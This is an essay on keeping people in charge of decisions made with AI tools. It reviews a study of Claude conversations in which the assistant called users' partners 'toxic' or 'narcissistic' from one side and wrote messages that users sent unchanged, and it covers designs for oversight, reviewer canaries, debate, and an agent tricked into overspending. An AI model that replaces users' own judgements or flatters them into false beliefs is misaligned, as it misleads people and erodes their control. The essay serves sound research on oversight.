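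Alternatives matter least when the adviser is clearly the right one, since the person seeking advice would have chosen that adviser anyway. They matter more over time. For example, a hospital with only one diagnostic tool can't compare it with others, and the supplier has less reason to keep it good. Even a patient on a remote island with a single surgeon has the alternative of declining treatment.

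By these tests, a person can decide a great deal without checking any of the advice. Correspondence chess players who follow their engines know why they trust them and can switch engines at will, but the players all share one fixed aim, which leaves them little else to contribute. The office manager gave her tax tool no aim beyond a finished return.

### Handing over judgements about one's own life

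People have begun to defer to chatbots on matters where the goals are most clearly their own. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025. AI models read and rated the conversations, so that no person had to see them. The ratings cover three risks: that a conversation leaves the user with false beliefs, replaces her value judgements with the assistant's, or leads her to act against her own values.

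| What the ratings found | Share of conversations | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for false beliefs | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against her own values | 0.018% | 5,600 |

Severe potential for the other two risks was even rarer, though each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. The rates depend heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three risks, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of the total. At a hypothetical 100 million conversations a day, the rate in the last row of the table would amount to 18,000 conversations daily.

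In the worst conversations about relationships, users repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong. The assistant called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side, and told users to leave. Others asked for messages to send to a partner or relative and sent them word for word. Users rarely pushed back, though some who had sent the messages returned to say that they had regretted it immediately, or that "it wasn't me".

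These people kept formal authority throughout, since nothing happened until they pressed send. But many of them gave up the part of the decision that no adviser could know better than they did. They also had no track record by which to judge the advice, because nobody records which partners were really narcissists.

Sharma and colleagues judge harm by whether a person ends up with accurate beliefs and with judgements and actions that reflect her values, so they don't count deference itself as a harm. Children defer to parents, patients treat doctors as authorities, and someone who can no longer navigate by the stars has lost nothing that matters if she has GPS. This test is a reasonable measure of harm, but it doesn't show who made the decision. If the assistant's message happened to express exactly what the sender felt, she would pass the test even if she would have sent any other message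 just as readily.

The figures are rough. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, the data come from one product, and the ratings come from Claude itself. In a validation test, more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, so "mild" and "moderate" counted as a match. The signs of actual harm are probably an undercount, because someone who regrets following the advice may never return to mention it. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say whether the assistant, its users or the kind of person who leaves ratings had changed.

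Those user ratings are the most troubling result for anyone who hopes people will stop deferring when it goes badly. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to the average conversation. They rated conversations well below average when there were signs that they had acted against their own values, so they could tell something was wrong. But they rated conversations above average when there were signs that they had come to believe something false. A right to withdraw doesn't help people who are pleased with advice that has misled them.

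## Tool designs meant to keep the person deciding

Someone who is pleased with advice that has misled her won't look for a better adviser, and telling her to be more careful probably won't help either, so some researchers and developers want to change the tools. In January 2025, Vitalik Buterin gave this aim a slogan, "mecha suits for the human mind", which he contrasted with "independent self-replicating intelligent life" in a post reproduced in Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin Sounds Alarm on AI Balancing Risks With Revolutionary Potential*. In science fiction, a mecha suit is a powered machine that a person wears or rides in and that follows her movements with far more strength than she has.

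### How Buterin's proposal developed

*My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) argues that technology has mostly made life much better, but that people must choose its direction deliberately instead of leaving it to the pursuit of profit. Buterin calls his preferred direction d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. The sequel, *d/acc: one year later* (Buterin, 2025), describes it as speeding up technologies that improve defence more than attack and that spread power instead of handing it to a small elite.

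In the 2023 essay, Buterin also concedes a serious problem with relying on better tools to keep people in charge. Unless a world government polices every small group with a few computer chips, he writes, somebody will eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people, and "no combination of humans using tools with their hands" could hold its own against it. He proposes connecting people more closely to their machines. A brain–computer interface, which links the brain directly to a computer, could cut each exchange between them from seconds to milliseconds and reduce the mental effort of getting a computer to gather facts or carry out a plan. Later steps, which he admits get weird, might include improving the brain biologically and running a person's mind on a computer.

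Most of Buterin's later statements are about tools that people could use now. According to BlockTempo (2025), in January 2025 he pointed to video generators that let the user adjust the result as it forms, instead of typing a request and waiting. That August he complained that developers were making AI as "agentic" as possible. In a post that Coinspeaker quotes, he wrote that more paths for human input would give better output "now for quite a while going forward" and would be safer. MyToken's *Vitalik Buterin Criticizes Agentic AI, Calls for Editable Models and Neurotech Integration* adds that he preferred models with good editing functions to those that only create from scratch. He also wished for a brain interface that would show him something as the model made it, detect how he felt about each part, and adjust it.

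In February 2026 a developer described an AI agent that could earn money, improve itself and make copies. Buterin replied that such projects would raise the risk of an "irreversible anti-human outcome" as AI grew more powerful, ForkLog reports. A month later, in *AI With Us, Not Without Us* (2026), he compared the AI he wants to a bicycle, and the AI he doesn't want to a car whose passenger is supposed to go to sleep. In November, in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he wrote that AI had gone from chatbots to proving the Riemann hypothesis in two years, and that nobody should have more than medium confidence about what comes next.

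### What a suit would have to do

A mecha suit adds strength to a movement its wearer has already chosen. AI tools usually make part of the choice, as the tax tool did with the van. Anyone who compares them to mecha suits is therefore assuming that the person still decides, which is what the designer has to achieve.

Buterin's definition of superintelligence also limits the idea. He says AI reaches that level when a human in the loop no longer adds any value, and that chess programs got there only in the last ten years. Correspondence chess players still choose every move, so in one sense the suit works as intended, but their choices almost never change the result. The "quite a while" may therefore already be over in some fields.

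Whether a faster link to the brain would help depends on what is slow. The office manager can already click "approve" in a second, but she doesn't understand depreciation, and a faster connection to the same tool wouldn't teach her. A device that detected her feelings could make things worse. If she felt uneasy about an unfamiliar deduction, a tool that adjusted its output until the unease went away would be learning to get approved. The device makes more sense for a film director, because how the director feels about a scene largely determines whether it is right.

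Reducing mental effort is the more promising half of his answer. In the Aghion–Tirole example, the boss with the very good adviser informed herself about 14.5% of proposals. If a new tool made this half as hard, she would inform herself about 29%, and the adviser's proposal would go through in 67% of cases instead of 81%. For her to inform herself about 55% of proposals, as she did with her weaker adviser, checking would have to become nearly four times as easy. So a design that makes checking slightly easier won't restore the control lost to a much better tool.

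### Smaller pieces and live editing

With live editing, a person delegates only a sentence, a shot or a few lines of code at a time, and can change the result before the tool builds on it. Buterin wants AI that updates in real time as its user gives feedback.

Giving the person small pieces to review isn't enough, because they also need to have a view about each piece. Claude Code's users push back far more often on plans than on single commands, even though a command is much smaller. The batch review that Mitchell and colleagues recommend can meet this condition, because the reviewer judges related actions side by side. For consequential work, an organisation could add another reviewer.

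Live editing takes up the user's time. If an agent works for an hour while she does something else, she needs only a few minutes to read the result. If she edits as it goes, she is busy for the whole hour and can't run four other agents. Stopping for approval takes less of her attention but adds waiting. Suppose a job takes the agent 20 minutes, and the user takes ten minutes on average to notice a question and two to answer it. The job then takes 32 minutes with one stop and 80 with five.

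### Plans, limits and alternatives

Reviewing a plan puts the user's one checkpoint where she knows most, but she approves only a description of the work, and the agent may then do something else.

Limits on the agent's authority can close part of the gap. Buterin's example is an agent that pays for coffee. If its owner gives it her private key, the secret code that controls all her cryptocurrency, something on the internet might trick it into spending all of it. If she gives it $10 a day, she can lose at most $10 a day, even if she never looks. He suggests deciding in advance which actions the agent may take alone, which need the person's confirmation, and which need confirmation from an independent model. The owner then decides how much she is prepared to lose, but not what the agent buys. Such limits work well for money, but nobody can state one that would have flagged the choice of how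 to deduct the van, because both ways were legal and ordinary.

For cases like that, Mitchell and colleagues propose that an agent show alternatives at consequential points instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. Lumbroso uses a stricter format, in which the agent records the options, its recommendation, reasons and confidence, and a falsifier, meaning a fact that would overturn the recommendation. An honest falsifier for the van would have been a rise in the firm's tax rate. The office manager knew a rise was coming, so she could have used the falsifier without understanding depreciation.

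A falsifier, meaning a stated condition that would change a tool's recommendation, may be wrong, but someone can test it. For example, an auditor could enter a higher tax rate and see whether the recommendation changes. Lumbroso proposes scoring an agent's records by whether a second reader can use them to predict what the agent does when conditions change.

The evidence for this format is thin. In one of his episodes, an AI model designed the initial architecture of a software project in a few hours and returned six open questions, which he answered from his phone. He presents these episodes as illustrations and accepts that a skilled practitioner might have got good results anyway. The format also works only if the tool recognises that it is making a choice.

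### Asking before telling

A person who commits to an answer before seeing the tool's can't simply adopt the tool's answer, and any disagreement becomes visible. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, reports the best-known test, in which 199 people chose healthier substitutes for ingredients in meals with advice from a simulated AI. Some saw the advice immediately, with an explanation. Others had to answer first, wait for the advice, or click to ask for it. These obstacles, which the researchers call cognitive forcing functions, made people less likely to follow wrong advice. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

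A later trial with specialists was less encouraging about accuracy. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Radiologists who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the tool's finding were less likely to agree with the tool, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to ask a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it, and they took no longer over the task.

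Answering before seeing the tool's advice seems to make people more independent, but not necessarily better at telling good advice from bad. A hospital whose tool is much better than its staff might drop the practice if it cares only about accuracy, but it has more reason to keep it if it wants staff to make the decisions. It can save time by asking for an answer first on only some cases, since a pharmacist might take five minutes to work out a dose but only half a minute to review the tool's.

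| Policy | Average minutes per dose | Hours for 1,000 doses |
|---|---|---|
| She only looks over the tool's dose | 0.5 | 8 |
| She works out one dose in ten first | 1.0 | 17 |
| She works out every dose first | 5.5 | 92 |

Working out one dose in ten first doubles the pharmacist's time, but working out every dose first takes eleven times as long, which would remove most of the reason for having the tool. The sample gives her some practice and shows whether the tool has changed. If she knows in advance which doses will be sampled, though, she may still approve the other nine without thinking.

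### Rival advisers and error finders

Two advisers who argue for different answers can show a person the weak points. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked people questions about stories they hadn't read. Two language models that had read the story argued for opposite answers, and software marked which of their quotations came from the text. People chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. They still relied on the models for almost everything they knew about the story, but they could compare the arguments and trust the marked quotations.

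If one tool had recommended an immediate deduction and another had recommended spreading it out, the office manager would at least have seen that there were two methods. But rival models, like second opinions from human experts, help only to the extent that their errors are independent, and Buterin doubts that today's models are independent enough. He says there are perhaps twenty models, but that they are "more like three" because developers use the same data and train models on one another's outputs.

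He also suggests using prediction markets to "distil" scarce human judgement so that it covers more cases. A hospital might have a panel of experts judge a few cases thoroughly, while traders, human or AI, bet on what the panel would conclude about all of them. Traders would make money if they predicted the panel well and lose it if they didn't, so over time the market should come to imitate the panel. The experts would set the standard for every case while deciding only a few themselves, much like the people who write the rules for Claude Code's automated check.

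Other tools look for errors directly. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. People working with the critic found about as many bugs as it did alone, but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist.

Explanations shown alongside a tool's answer tend to make people accept right and wrong advice alike. But Lumbroso cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who found that people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency. Both give people something to test, as the verified quotations did in the debates and as a proof checker does in the extreme case.

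Faas and colleagues asked experts to check AI-graded tests. The experts preferred to guide their checks by what they knew of the AI's weaknesses, such as a tendency to award undeserved points, or to concentrate on borderline grades. They also wanted to discuss cases with other reviewers. Faas and colleagues used these preferences to write twelve design considerations, but the participants built only paper prototypes, so nobody knows yet whether the resulting screens would help them catch more errors.

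### Breaks, rotation and practice

Mitchell and colleagues add measures that don't depend on reviewers noticing their own lapses in attention. Employers would enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, and split long periods of supervision among several people. They would not assign reviewers outputs they benefit from approving, and would remove productivity targets that discourage careful review. Reviewers would also regularly do the underlying work without AI.

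These proposals come mostly from research on other kinds of work, and Mitchell and colleagues report no trials of them with AI agents. Breaks alone probably wouldn't be enough, because Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

Doctors who regularly did colonoscopies without AI might keep the skill they had before the tool arrived, which would help if the tool failed. But this practice wouldn't enable them to judge cases that were always beyond them. It would also harm patients if the doctors missed growths that the tool would have found.

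Planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, are probably the most useful item on their list, because they measure whether any of the others work. If a company plants one bad request in every hundred and a reviewer handles 500 requests a day, she will see about 100 planted ones in 20 working days, enough to estimate her detection rate to within about ten percentage points. If she misses several in a row, the company could give her a break or retrain her. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge performance. Reviewers who know they are being scored may start refusing anything unusual, so the company would also have to count the good requests they refuse.

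### The competition objection

All of these designs take time, and people who skip them may outcompete people who don't. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that an agent that acts will be faster and cheaper than a tool that only advises, because the tool has to wait for a person before anything happens. Gwern adds that agents will be better at thinking, because a system that can choose actions can choose which data to learn from, what to compute and when to look something up. If that is right, limiting an AI to advice makes the advice worse as well as slower.

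*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to whole societies. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and cooperate. As AI replaces that participation, the pressure to serve people weakens even if nobody intends it, and anyone who refuses to hand decisions to AI falls behind those who hand them over.

Buterin accepts some of this. He says the AI he wants is harder to scale, at least to $10 trillion within two years. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, he said that if AI grows faster than exponentially, whoever is slightly ahead pulls further ahead. A small delay for human input could then become a large disadvantage.

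The usual reply is that speed is worth less when errors are expensive. Suppose two firms do the same work, earn $100 per task, and use an AI that makes a serious error in 1% of tasks. One reviews nothing and completes 100 tasks a day. The other reviews every task at $10 each, completes 25 a day, and catches 60% of the errors.

| Cost of one error | Daily profit without review | Daily profit with review |
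|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $9,000 | $2,150 |
| $5,000 | $5,000 | $1,750 |
| $10,000 | $0 | $1,250 |
| $20,000 | −$10,000 | $250 |

Review pays when an error would cost more than about $8,600. If a better model cuts the error rate to 0.1% and nothing else changes, that threshold rises to about $86,000. So the reply is sound, but it covers less of the economy as AI improves. It also assumes that reviewers stay as good at finding errors as those errors become rarer and harder to find.

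It also assumes that the firm pays for its mistakes. Cigna had little reason to slow down, because patients bore most of the cost of a wrong denial. Buterin's January 2025 essay proposes legal liability for AI's users, deployers and developers, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc: one year later"* (2025). Liability would shift some of those costs to the firm that chose the fast design, giving it a financial reason to employ careful reviewers.

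Slower tools have a more durable advantage where people disagree about the aim or haven't settled on one. Even with a faster agent, the patient with the thyroid growth still has to work out how much her voice matters to her. If the agent guesses, she may get an operation she would have refused. The minister also has to persuade the people below the dam that the remaining risk is acceptable. In these cases the time the person spends is part of the work, so a competing tool that skips it leaves part of the work undone.

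Customers may still prefer a rival's easier product. Buçinca's participants disliked the designs that protected them best, even with no rival product on offer. An employer can require staff to use a slower design they would not choose themselves, but a person using a chatbot at home can switch to an easier one in a minute.

Neither reply applies to the case Buterin conceded in 2023. An opponent that thinks a thousand times faster doesn't lose customers when it makes a mistake, and it doesn't need to consult anyone about its aims. Against such an opponent, an interface that let people approve their own AI's moves in milliseconds would remove the delay, but they would have no time to understand what they were approving.
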